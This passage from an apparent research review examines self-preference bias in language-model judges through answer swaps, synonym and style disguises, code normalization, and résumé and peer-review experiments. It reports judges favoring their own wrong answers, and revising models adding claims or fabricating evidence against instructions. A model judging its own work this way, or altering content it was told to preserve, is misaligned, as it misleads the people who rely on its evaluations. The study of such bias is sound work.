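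A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it treats that answer as correct, as with the background passages in the study by Tan and colleagues. The basic swap does not rule this out, because the replacement may state a different wrong answer. The researchers therefore ran another check using only replacements with the same wrong final answer, so only the reasoning and wording could differ. Three of the eleven judges still favored their own version: Llama 3.3 70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5 32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5 72B by 7.9. The other eight slightly favored the other model's version.

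Shared mistakes also make it less clear that uncertainty explains the 89.6%. In the swap, judges often voted for other models' wrong answers too. They might have been guessing, or they might have confidently made the same mistake as the other model. Roytburg and colleagues found that a judge's votes were about as uncertain on its own wrong answers as on another model's. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the question, but it does not show which explanation is right.

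*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a related pattern in medical questions about images. Models accepted their own answers more readily than other models' answers, and on average the difference was larger when the answers were wrong. A general preference for their own style would not by itself explain that increase, but a model that misreads a scan when answering could easily misread it again when checking.

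The three judges that favored their own version of the same wrong answer could still be responding to style, because the swap changes the wording along with the author. Experiments can hold the wording fixed by changing the judge instead, as Awuni and colleagues did with families of models and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did with medical answers. In the medical study, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. Because all the judges ranked the same text, neither its quality nor its persuasiveness can explain the difference, although a judge's preference for prose like its own still can. The result also depends on whether judges score or rank the answers. One judge scored its own answer 0.75 points lower than the others did on a five-point scale, yet ranked it above 93.7% of its competitors.

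### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to compare equally good answers, so that a fair judge would have no reason to favor its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored each answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities, including accuracy and clarity. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

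Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted a vote for itself only if the model chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they had the model judge pairs of equally good answers by two other models and measured how often it chose one of them, the target, in both orders. Self-preference is the rate at which a model chose its own answers minus the rate at which it chose the target. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest self-preference, +0.307, because it chose its own answers in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, with rates of 19.3% for its own answers and 42.2% for the target.

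Seven of the 20 models often failed to pick the better of two answers even when the answers' quality scores were at least 2.5 points apart, so their results mean little. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, appeared unbiased, with a score of −0.001, only because it so rarely chose the same answer in both orders that both of its rates were below 1%. Of the other 13 models, six favored their own answers by more than 0.08, four favored other models' answers by more than 0.08, and three were in between.

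Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove the effects of order and of a judge's general style preferences, but it seems unable to remove the preferences. By their definition, each pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, with each answer as the target once. A judge that prefers numbered lists will choose the list when the list is the target and reject the other answer when that is the target, so the baseline is always half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its preferences. A judge that prefers lists and also writes them would therefore get a positive score even if it favored every model's lists equally.

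The answers are also only approximately equal in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the permitted gap between two "equal" answers. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, three human experts grouped answers of similar quality, and their groupings matched the automatic method's on 79.8% of pairs. In some of the remaining pairs, one answer is probably better, and a judge could be right to choose it.

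### Programs as gold judges

A program can settle some questions of quality without a human or model judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked twelve judges whether answers met requirements that a program could check. They measured how often each judge wrongly marked failed requirements as met. Dividing a judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for unrelated models' answers gives a ratio that is above 1 when the judge is more lenient toward its own answers.

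On a set of programming problems, eight of the twelve ratios were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5's verdicts on these problems were 97% accurate overall, so it seldom passed other models' faulty code, and passing even a modest share of its own would produce a large ratio. The ratio also compares failures on different problems, since a strong model tends to fail on the hard ones. Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty and report that judges still favor themselves. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of the twelve ratios were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was not among them.

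Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used the same prompts to test whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. They chose drafts that broke an instruction and paired each with an edit that IFEval's official checker confirmed would fix the problem without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit within the original conversation. A model from another family did the same in a new conversation, where the draft was described only as "a draft response".

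Across 85 drafts by four mid-sized models, the model that wrote the draft rejected 15.3% of the good edits, while the other models rejected 20.4%. This gap of −5.1 points is the opposite of what we would expect if models defended their own drafts, but its 95% confidence interval (−12.9 to +2.7) includes zero. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, so an effect as large as many of those that survived the answer swap could have gone undetected.

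The comparison also depends on which model is used as the outsider. The author models' rejection rates were all between 13.7% and 17.5%, but the outsiders' ranged from 8.8% on GPT-4o mini's drafts to 43.6% on Llama 3.3 70B's. Most of the variation between families therefore comes from how strict the outsiders were. Having every other model judge every draft would correct this.

The checker reliably detects whether a draft follows each instruction, but it does not measure the quality of the whole draft. In one case, an edit added a required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme, so the author rejected it. Authors cited a flaw in the edit, rather than a liking for the original, in 38 of their 39 rejections, so some of those rejections may have been good editing.

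### Prose with no correct answer

Pombal and colleagues point out that people use language models as judges largely because no ground truth is available. That makes these controls hard to apply when a judge compares a person's prose with a model's. A seller and a model can both describe a kettle accurately, so there may be no cases in which the machine text is plainly wrong. Without such cases, an experimenter cannot separate deserved from undeserved preference or find an equally wrong text to replace the machine text with.

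A panel of models can judge answer quality, but it may have the same bias as the judge being tested. Chen, Wang and colleagues assume that the panel members' biases are small or vary around zero, so that they roughly cancel. A preference for machine prose that the members share would not cancel. In the product study by Laurito and colleagues, a panel of similar models would probably have shared the judges' strong preference for GPT-4's descriptions, so the judges would have appeared to show little or no bias.

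The answer swap is also limited because it replaces one model's text with another model's. It can detect a judge's preference for its own text, but it would miss a general preference for machine text, which raises both probabilities and largely disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Roytburg and colleagues included human-written summaries among the references in their news experiment, but another model, GPT-5.2, decided which summaries were better.

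Chen, Wei and colleagues note that even a persuasive essay has parts that can be checked, such as its facts and logic. Experimenters could match human and machine texts on those parts, but the texts would still differ in clarity. Clarity is part of quality, but it depends on word choice and sentence form, which are also part of style.

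## Disguising a model's own answers by rewording them

If a judge favors its own answers because of their wording, rewording them without changing their meaning should weaken the preference. Experimenters have tried this in three ways, each removing more of the difference in style between the two answers than the one before.

| Manipulation | Who does the rewording | Which answer changes | Difference in style that remains |
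|---|---|---|---|
| Replace two words with synonyms | A model that is not one of the judges | The judge's own | Almost all of it |
| Rewrite in a common style | A third model | Both | Whatever the rewriter fails to remove |
| Put the competitor's answer in the judge's words | The judge | The competitor's | Probably little, since the judge has worded both |

If a judge still prefers an answer after it has been fully reworded, the preference is hard to attribute to the original wording, because only the content still comes from the original model. The result is more difficult to interpret if the preference disappears, because rewording can also change the answer's quality, its meaning or how predictable it is to the judge.

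### Two synonyms

Mahbub and Feng hypothesized that judges favor their own answers partly because they recognize them. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 on 2,086 reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each question is about a story or magazine article of about 4,200 words and has four options, one of them correct. The models chose an option and gave a short reason.

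A judge then saw the passage, the question and two models' answers, and picked the answer it judged correct. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs with exactly one correct answer, and only the verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were shown in the opposite order. When DeepSeek-V3 compared its own answers with other models', it picked its own 73% of the time, but its own was correct only 66% of the time. The weaker models picked their own answers less often than those answers were correct.

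The main tests use cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, so every vote for itself was undeserved. In a separate conversation, the researchers also asked the judge which of the two answers it had written. Judges tended to pick the answer they had voted for, with a correlation of 0.63. This fits the recognition hypothesis, but a judge that cannot recognize its own writing might claim the answer it judged correct, which would produce the same correlation.

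Mahbub and Feng disguised the judge's answer by having Llama 3.3 70B replace two words in the answer's reasoning with synonyms, avoiding very common words and any that appeared in the question. They left the competitor's answer unchanged. They chose such a small edit because some detectors of machine text rely on a similar effect, in which changing a few words affects a text's perplexity more for the model that wrote it than for other models.

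Self-recognition fell, especially among the stronger judges, and the judges chose their own wrong answers less often. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges:

| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer, before | After | Identified its own answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
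| GLM-4.5 Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Every figure moved in the predicted direction, but most of the preference remained. Mistral's results do not fit the recognition hypothesis well. It almost never identified its own answers, yet it chose them in nearly three-quarters of the cases where they were wrong. Its preference also fell the most among the four models, while its self-recognition barely changed.

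The edit can also make a judge less likely to choose its own answer when that answer is correct. When Mahbub and Feng included such cases, the edit raised overall accuracy for six of the nine judges, with changes ranging from a gain of 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B to a loss of 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

### Did the edits make the answers worse?

A badly chosen synonym can make an answer clumsy, and a fair judge might then like it less. To check for this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same original and edited pairs to judges that had written neither answer. If an edit reduced a judge's votes for its own answer by ten points and other judges' votes for that answer by two, damage to the answer would explain about two of the ten points. In the experiment, all the judges reacted significantly more to the edits when the answer was their own.

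The researchers also hired 30 people to compare the original and edited versions of 500 answers. Five people judged each pair, and their judgments showed no significant difference in quality. Together, the two checks make it unlikely that general damage to the answers caused most of the effect.

The checks do not show that recognition caused the effect. An edit that makes a text less predictable mainly to its own author would also affect self-judgments more than third-party judgments, even if the judge could not tell whose text it was. The third-party judges may also have been surer of their verdicts, since many of them had probably answered the questions correctly, while the first judge had answered all of them wrongly. Swapping in two synonyms is more likely to change an uncertain verdict than a firm one.

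### Restyled programs

Researchers can check that rewritten code has kept its meaning by running it. Mahbub and Feng used programming problems that the judge had solved incorrectly and a competitor had solved correctly. The judges were Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, each paired with six competitors. Another model changed the style of the judge's program, for example by turning step-by-step instructions into a declarative form, but left the comments unchanged. The researchers discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output no longer matched the original's on the test cases.

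The judges became more accurate in 8 of the 12 pairings and less accurate in none. Llama 3.3 70B gained the most when paired with GPT-3.5, picking the correct program in 12 of 22 cases (54.5%) instead of 5 (22.7%), though these samples are small. Self-recognition fell in only 7 of the 12 pairings, and in the pairing with the largest accuracy gain it rose slightly, from 13.6% to 14.3%.

The test cases show that restyling did not change what the program does on those inputs, but not that its mistake is equally easy to see in both versions. If restyling makes a bug more obvious, a judge could reject the program even if it is no less biased toward its own answers. Verdicts from third-party judges would also help here, but Mahbub and Feng report them only for the reading-comprehension answers.

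### One style for both answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues had a third model rewrite both answers. Their bias score, which compares a judge's votes for itself with the votes of a panel, comes from a simple model of how a judge chooses:

chance that the judge picks its own answer = σ(δ + b)
bias score = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Here δ is the difference in quality between the judge's answer and the competitor's, and b is the judge's bias toward its own answer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The panel's verdicts serve as a proxy for σ(δ), an unbiased judge's choice.

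The score measures the effect of the bias on verdicts, and that effect depends on how close the two answers are in quality. A bias of b = 0.4 adds about 10 percentage points to the judge's chance of picking its own answer when the two are equally good (δ = 0), but only about 4 when its own answer is clearly better (δ = 2). A rewrite that changes the difference in quality can therefore change the score even if b stays the same.

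The experiment used everyday requests with answers of at most 200 words. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style, so Chen, Wang and colleagues removed it from the panel, leaving GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The Llama models in this test were base versions, which had not been through chat training.

| Judge | Competitor | Common style | Bias before | Bias after |
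|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 18.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Adding the two scores in each pair cancels any bias in the panel, because a panel that overrates one model underrates the other by the same amount. The sum is the difference between how often the two judges choose the same model's answers. It fell from 22.0 points to 8.6 for the Llama pair and from 10.4 to 7.1 for the Qwen pair, so panel bias doesn't explain the fall. The original Llama scores also added up to 22.0 when DeepSeek-V3 was still on the panel, at 21.6 and 0.4.

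A fall in the bias score after rewording could still come from a change in quality. In an invented example, Llama 3.1 8B is a poor judge that guesses, so it picks its own answer 50% of the time. A panel prefers its answers in 31% of cases, which gives a bias score of 19 points. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrites both sets of answers. This probably helps the small model's clumsier answers more, and the panel now prefers them in 43% of cases. The score falls to 7 points, although the judge is guessing exactly as before. The combined score would fall too if the larger model's choices reflected the improvement. Small judges do sometimes guess like this, as the answer swap by Roytburg and colleagues showed for Qwen2.5 0.5B.

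Chen, Wang and colleagues checked whether rewriting had changed the meaning of the answers. They used a model to convert each text into numbers representing its meaning, then plotted the original and rewritten answers of the chat-trained Llama 3.1 70B in two dimensions. The two sets of points overlapped heavily. This is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved, because answers to the same requests cover the same topics and would probably overlap even if individual claims had changed. The plot also doesn't cover the base Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell the most.

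They also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations to make the models more alike. The bias scores were then 2.1% and 1.1%, compared with 6.1% and 7.6% for the companies' own chat versions. Shared training may align the models' preferences as well as their writing styles, so this result cannot separate the two effects.

### The rewriter's own style

A model that rewrites an answer also leaves traces of its own style. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), paraphrasing human and machine texts with a language model made them harder to attribute from a model's internal activity. The paper describes machine paraphrasing as a kind of spoofing. When one model rewrites both answers, its style should be about equally present in each and so should not directly favor either. But if the model rewrites only one answer, as in the synonym and code tests, a judge may react to the rewriter's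 style rather than to the loss of the judge's own style.

A model's text keeps some distinctive features even when it shares a broad style with other models' text. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), researchers instructed several models to write as a pirate or as a scientist. Each model was still more certain in its predictions after reading its own pirate text than after reading another model's. Text in a common "humorous" style could keep similar traces, although a third model writes it.

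Fixed rules can remove style from code without a rewriting model. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, stripped the comments, built-in documentation and type annotations from pairs of programs, gave the local variables neutral names and standardized the layout. For the five main models in the study, every program's test result stayed the same.

They then asked models which program was better, without saying who had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of the original pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Claude's in 63.4% of the same pairs. The 11.8-point difference is Claude's self-preference relative to Gemini. After the clean-up, Claude chose its own program 1.1 points less often than Gemini chose Claude's.

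Much of the original preference seems to have been a preference for documented code. When only one program in a pair had built-in documentation, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. When two other models had written the programs, it still did so 76% of the time. Claude documents almost all of its own programs, so this preference favors them even if Claude never recognizes them as its own. Even after the clean-up, a simple trained classifier could identify the author of most programs.

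The clean-up is a stronger test of style than rewriting by a model, because the rules cannot improve an argument or add a favorite phrase. But it removes several features at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also made 72 of the Claude and DeepSeek pairs identical, leaving 184, which is too few to rule out a preference of a few points.

Barkhordar and Thapa asked models to pick out their own program from a pair. Across 14 combinations of judge and competitor, a judge's success correlated at 0.93 with how often its own program was the longer one, so most judges were apparently picking the longer program. A disguise can therefore lower measured self-recognition by removing a cue such as length or documentation, even if the judge never recognized its own program.

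### When the judge rewords its competitor

Mahbub and Feng had each judge reword the competitor's answer without changing its meaning. They expected the judge to have more trouble identifying its own answer because it had now worded both. If changing two words reduces self-preference by hiding the judge's style, giving both answers that style should reduce it further.

Instead, self-recognition rose, and the judges chose their own wrong answers more often. The researchers attribute this to the judges relying on the answers' content once style was no longer a guide. A judge would choose the answer that matched its own conclusion, which would usually be the one it had written. It could also use this match to recognize its own answer. For example, if it still selects option B as correct, it can label the answer defending option B as its own.

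Agreement is therefore another possible explanation besides style, as it was for the background passages in the study by Tan and colleagues. Rewording an answer cannot remove this explanation if the meaning stays the same. The result does count against familiar style as the only cause of self-preference, because rewording should then have reduced the preference.

The rise may have causes other than agreement. The judge had to restate an argument for an option it had rejected, and it may have weakened the argument. The competitor's original wording may also have helped it win some votes, an advantage that rewording would remove. Third-party judges could have tested both possibilities by comparing the original and reworded versions, but Mahbub and Feng report no such check for this manipulation.

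### Crossing the answers and the arguments

Mahbub and Feng then test whether a judge prefers the answer it agrees with or the one written in its own style. Suppose the judge has wrongly chosen option B and its competitor has correctly chosen option C. In the crossed test, the judge writes an argument for C and the competitor writes one for B. The judge then chooses between the competitor's argument for B, which the judge originally picked, and its own argument for C, which it rejected.

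The two weaker judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, became less accurate and tended to stay with their original wrong option when the competitor argued for it. The three stronger judges became more accurate, choosing the correct option more often when they had written the argument for it themselves. Mahbub and Feng conclude that agreement matters more for the weaker judges and that the stronger ones favor their own writing even when it contradicts their earlier choice.

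A difference in persuasiveness could produce the same split, since stronger models probably write better arguments. A weak judge often sees a stronger competitor argue for the wrong option, while a strong judge has itself written a good argument for the right one. Both could simply be choosing the better argument, whoever wrote it. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they did not control for persuasiveness, tone or length. Showing the crossed pairs to third-party judges would reveal how much of the split remains when every judge reads the same arguments.

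### Separating agreement from style

If agreement is the cause, a judge should also favor other models' answers when they state what it believes. Awuni and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favored models that function similarly to themselves, which is consistent with this. Roytburg and colleagues tested something close to it when they applied their answer swap to the reading-comprehension questions, replacing the judge's wrong answer with other models' wrong answers:

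| Judge | Probability for own wrong answer | For another model's wrong answer | Extra, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |

Each row is based on more than 2,100 cases. The two small judges gave other models' wrong answers a higher probability than their own, so they had no extra preference for their own answers that a disguise could remove. Yet Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gain in overall accuracy from the two synonyms, which a weaker self-preference is unlikely to explain. Llama 4 Scout showed an extra preference for its own wrong answers, but we cannot tell from the basic swap whether that preference came from the answers' style or from the model's agreement with them.

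Roytburg and colleagues came closer to separating style from agreement with the conclusion by comparing answers that reached the same wrong conclusion. Most judges showed no extra preference for their own version of these answers, as one would expect if agreement with the conclusion mattered most. The three large judges that still favored their own version may have done so because of its style or because of its reasoning steps. Rewriting both versions in one style would help to decide between these explanations, but neither Roytburg and colleagues nor Mahbub and Feng combined such rewriting with identical wrong conclusions.

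Mahbub and Feng doubt that any disguise could remove self-preference completely, because a judge has to rely on its own beliefs about what is correct. They suggest trying to stop judges from relying too heavily on those beliefs.

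## Texts with two authors: model-revised human writing and human-edited model writing

The rewording experiments start from a model's answer. In everyday use, a person often writes a draft that a model revises, or edits a draft that a model wrote. These texts give experimenters another way to separate content from wording, because one party supplies most of the content and the other much of the wording.

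The full design has four versions of each text. A person and a model each write a draft from the same facts, and then a person and a model each revise both drafts. In an invented example, a judge compares every version of a résumé summary with the same reference summary and picks the four versions this often:

| Draft by | Revised by a person | Revised by a model |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 50% | 70% |
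| A model | 55% | 73% |

The gains of 20 and 18 points within rows estimate the effect of the reviser's style, because the draft stays the same and only the reviser changes. Changing the draft but keeping the reviser, as each column does, gives gains of only 5 and 3 points, which estimate the effect of what the drafter chose to write about. This judge's preferences therefore depend mainly on who revised the text.

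The row comparison isolates style only if revisers leave the content alone, and the column comparison isolates content only if they replace the drafter's style. Light editing therefore suits the first comparison and heavy editing the second. The design also needs a human reviser, since a model-revised text may have an advantage over an untouched draft simply because it was revised.

### The résumé experiment

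*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied résumés that job seekers wrote before language models were widely used. The cleaned dataset contains 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, each with a short summary written by the candidate.

In the main experiment, the researchers deleted the human-written summary from each résumé and gave a model the rest, so the model wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words rather than revising the old one. The work history, education and skills stayed the same. Each of nine models then saw only its own summary and the human one for the same candidate, in random order, and had to pick the stronger candidate.

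Xu and colleagues define bias as how often a judge picks its own summary minus how often it picks the human one, so a judge that picks its own 95% of the time has a bias of 90 points. Six of the nine models had biases between 93 and 98 points, and the other three ranged from −3 to 57.

To control for quality, the researchers fitted a regression to each judge's choices:

log-odds of choosing a summary = β × (1 if the judge wrote it) + measured features of the text
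bias = (e^β − 1)/(e^β + 1)

The features include length, tone, use of pronouns and similarity to the rest of the résumé. For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives a bias of 82 points. Bias ranged from 67 to 82 points for the same six models, given as "67% to 82%" in the study's summary, and from −1 to 28 points for the other three.

These adjusted figures are hard to interpret because many of the features measure style as much as quality, and they capture little of each summary's content. In one published example, the human summary describes a friendly, analytical person who can resolve network issues. GPT-4o's version for the same candidate mentions a university degree, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A judge picking the stronger candidate from the summaries alone has good reason to choose GPT-4o's version.

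The researchers also asked people to choose the better summary, with access to the original résumé but not to who wrote each version. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even where people preferred the human-written one. This is better evidence of bias, but only three people rated each type of comparison, with 30 pairs each.

### Revising instead of replacing

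In a further check, each model revised the human summary instead of writing a new one. Its instructions were to make the wording clearer without adding or removing any skills, roles or claims. This check matches the top row of the two-by-two design, except that it uses an unrevised text where the design has one revised by a person.

The adjusted bias fell for all six of the strongly biased models, to between 47 and 69 points. GPT-4o's fell the most, from 82 to 49. Part of the new summaries' advantage may have come from the facts the models selected. Revision may also have kept more of the human style, which would reduce the bias even if content had no effect.

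Some models also changed the content despite being instructed not to. For example, one candidate claimed over 20 years of customer service expertise and an ability to establish rapport with clients. The smallest Llama model's revision added "driving business growth" and a "proven track record".

### The judge's own model or any model

A judge that prefers its own revision to the human original may simply prefer text that any model has revised. The direct test would be to have it compare the human original with another model's revision, but Xu and colleagues do not report one. They did have three judges compare their own summaries with each other's. Since both judges in each pairing chose between the same two writers, we can convert the published biases into shares and compare them:

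| Writers compared | Task | First writer's summary chosen by first writer | Chosen by second writer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | New summary | 63.9% | 69.6% | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B | New summary | 84.3% | 53.4% | +30.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | New summary | 72.5% | 49.2% | +23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | Revision | 76.2% | 74.3% | +1.9 |
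| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B | Revision | 64.5% | 49.2% | +15.3 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | Revision | 25.2% | 19.8% | +5.4 |

A positive difference means that each judge chooses its own writing more often than the other judge chooses it. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o show almost no such tendency. Both prefer DeepSeek's summaries, and GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's new summaries more often than DeepSeek did.

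The three largest differences all involve Llama, but its choices in those comparisons were close to 50%. Llama may have been guessing or showing order bias, and the data cannot rule out either because each pair appeared in only one order.

GPT-4o chose the other two models' revisions over its own in about three-quarters of pairs, but chose its own over the human original in about 90%. It would probably have chosen the other models' revisions over the human text too. Most of the advantage over human writing therefore seems to come from model revision in general, at least when GPT-4o is the judge. This fits Żatuchin's finding that models largely preferred the same product descriptions.

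### Shortlists and remedies

Xu and colleagues then simulated a hiring process. In each round, a judge saw two summaries for each of five candidates, one human-written and one of the judge's own, and picked four of the ten for interview. They ran 30 rounds for each of the 24 occupations with three judges. They report that candidates with the judge's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, though these figures are differences in percentage points, not ratios. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting. The judge's own summaries took an average of about two and a half of the four places at the low end of the range and more than three at the high end. The simulation included no summaries by other models, so it cannot show that applicants need to use the same model as the employer.

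The researchers tested two ways to reduce the bias. They first instructed the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumés and to focus on the content. This reduced the adjusted bias from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o, from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. They also tested a majority vote among the judge and two small Llama models, which reduced the bias to 30, 23 and 29 points, respectively.

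They chose both remedies to counter self-recognition, but the vote could reduce bias without affecting self-recognition. Two judges that choose at random agree half the time, and when they do, they outvote the third. This would cut an 82-point bias to 41 points, whatever its cause. It would also halve a judge's preference for summaries that really are better.

### Papers before and after polishing

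Peer review provides a similar test with much longer texts. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using four prompts. Both models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the papers before and after the rewriting. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and every judge raised more scores than it lowered. This was true even of Claude, which had rewritten none of the papers, so the gain does not require the reviser and judge to be the same model.

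The GPT judges tended to give larger increases than Claude, which Baumann and colleagues consider consistent with self-preference. But the GPT judges may also respond more strongly to polishing in general. Claude revised no papers, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

The gain also reflects more than style, because the rewriting model received an AI review of the paper along with the text and could respond to the review's objections. Some of the model's edits added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

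In *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each of 984 computational linguistics papers and then edited it in response, for ten rounds. Only cosmetic edits were allowed. Scores rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. When the model repeatedly scored unedited papers, scores rose for 27% and fell for 28%. Much of the apparent improvement was therefore noise, although the share of rises minus the share of falls was about 15 points higher with editing. A version that allowed the model to fabricate evidence did no better, with 36% rising and 28% falling. Because the same model edited and judged the papers, the experiment cannot show whether other judges would have scored the edited versions higher.

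Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, kept the reviser fixed and varied its instructions. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference papers in more confident and more cautious wording, with orders to preserve the scientific content. Six judges scored the originals and both rewrites from 1 to 10:

| Judge | Original | Confident rewrite | Cautious rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
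| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six judges scored the cautious version lowest. GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident version significantly higher than the original, Claude and Gemini scored it significantly lower, and the other two judges showed no significant difference. So judges do not always prefer a model's revision, even when the model is from their own family. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored both of Claude Opus 5's rewrites below the human originals.

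In a follow-up with three of the judges, adding hedges such as "may" and "suggests" to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three. The rewrites by Baumann and colleagues hedged more than the originals but still scored higher, so other changes probably raised their scores.

### What human editors would add

In the résumé experiment and these three peer-review experiments, people wrote the drafts and only models revised them. *LLM-REVal* (2025) also includes model-written papers. Judges preferred them to human papers on the same keyword in 66% of comparisons and preferred the human papers in 26%. The study also scored first revisions of both kinds of paper. But two papers on the same keyword report different research, so a difference between the revised versions could come from the science as well as from how the drafter presented it.

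A stronger test would have people edit model drafts of texts with fixed facts, such as résumé summaries. Suppose a judge prefers a model's draft to a human one, and an editor then rewrites the model's draft in their own words, keeping every fact. If the judge still prefers it, the likely cause is the model's selection or arrangement of facts. If not, the wording probably mattered, unless the editor made the text worse. To check for this, the same editors should also revise the human drafts.

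Human editing would also keep a rewriting model's style out of the text. Software that makes machine text sound human can introduce that style if it relies on a language model.

### When revision improves the text

A judge that prefers polished writing may be responding to real quality. Miletić and Falk (2026, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*) had GPT-3.5 improve passages from papers published before ChatGPT, using prompts that colleagues and students said they used on their own writing. Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 originals with their revisions, with two researchers judging each pair. On a scale from −2 (original strongly preferred) to 2 (revision strongly preferred), the average ratings were 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement, 0.12 for authenticity and 0.08 for trustworthiness, the last of which was not statistically significant.

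Experts found the revised passages somewhat clearer but preferred the original in many pairs. The researchers had removed pairs with obvious model artifacts, which probably helped the revisions. The ratings concern how the passages read, so they do not justify a higher score for the research itself. On hiring, Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which writing assistance improved résumés and led to more hires, so some of the preference for revised summaries may be justified.

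### Measuring the edit

A text described as "revised" may have changed a little or a lot. In a user study for *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), some people asked a model to comment on an essay they had written, others wrote one paragraph and had the model write the rest, and others had it write the whole essay.

Even light polishing can change content. Miletić and Falk found that the model often removed references when asked to improve a passage. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives an example of a model adding new information to a human-written peer review when asked only to polish it.

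The number of sentences a rewrite changes does not predict its effect on a judge. In the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the confident rewrites left 80% of sentences untouched and the cautious rewrites left 72%. Rewrites that imitated native and non-native English changed more, leaving only 57% and 67% untouched, yet the scores of these two versions hardly differed.

Common measures of similarity can also miss changes in meaning. All four rewrites scored between 0.997 and 0.999 out of 1 on one measure of shared meaning. On a stricter check of factual consistency, the cautious version scored 0.895 and the other three at least 0.963. Removing hedges and words of emphasis before the comparison raised the cautious version's score to 0.935, so those words caused part of the gap. They can count as style because they leave the experiment and its results unchanged, but "the method may improve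 accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy", and a judge could reasonably score it lower.

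## Matching or varying how predictable a text is

Rewriting a text also changes how predictable its words are to a judge. Some researchers suspect that predictability explains much of the preference for machine text. To test this, they compare equally predictable texts, or make a text more or less predictable while trying to preserve its meaning.

The usual measure is perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

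perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n]

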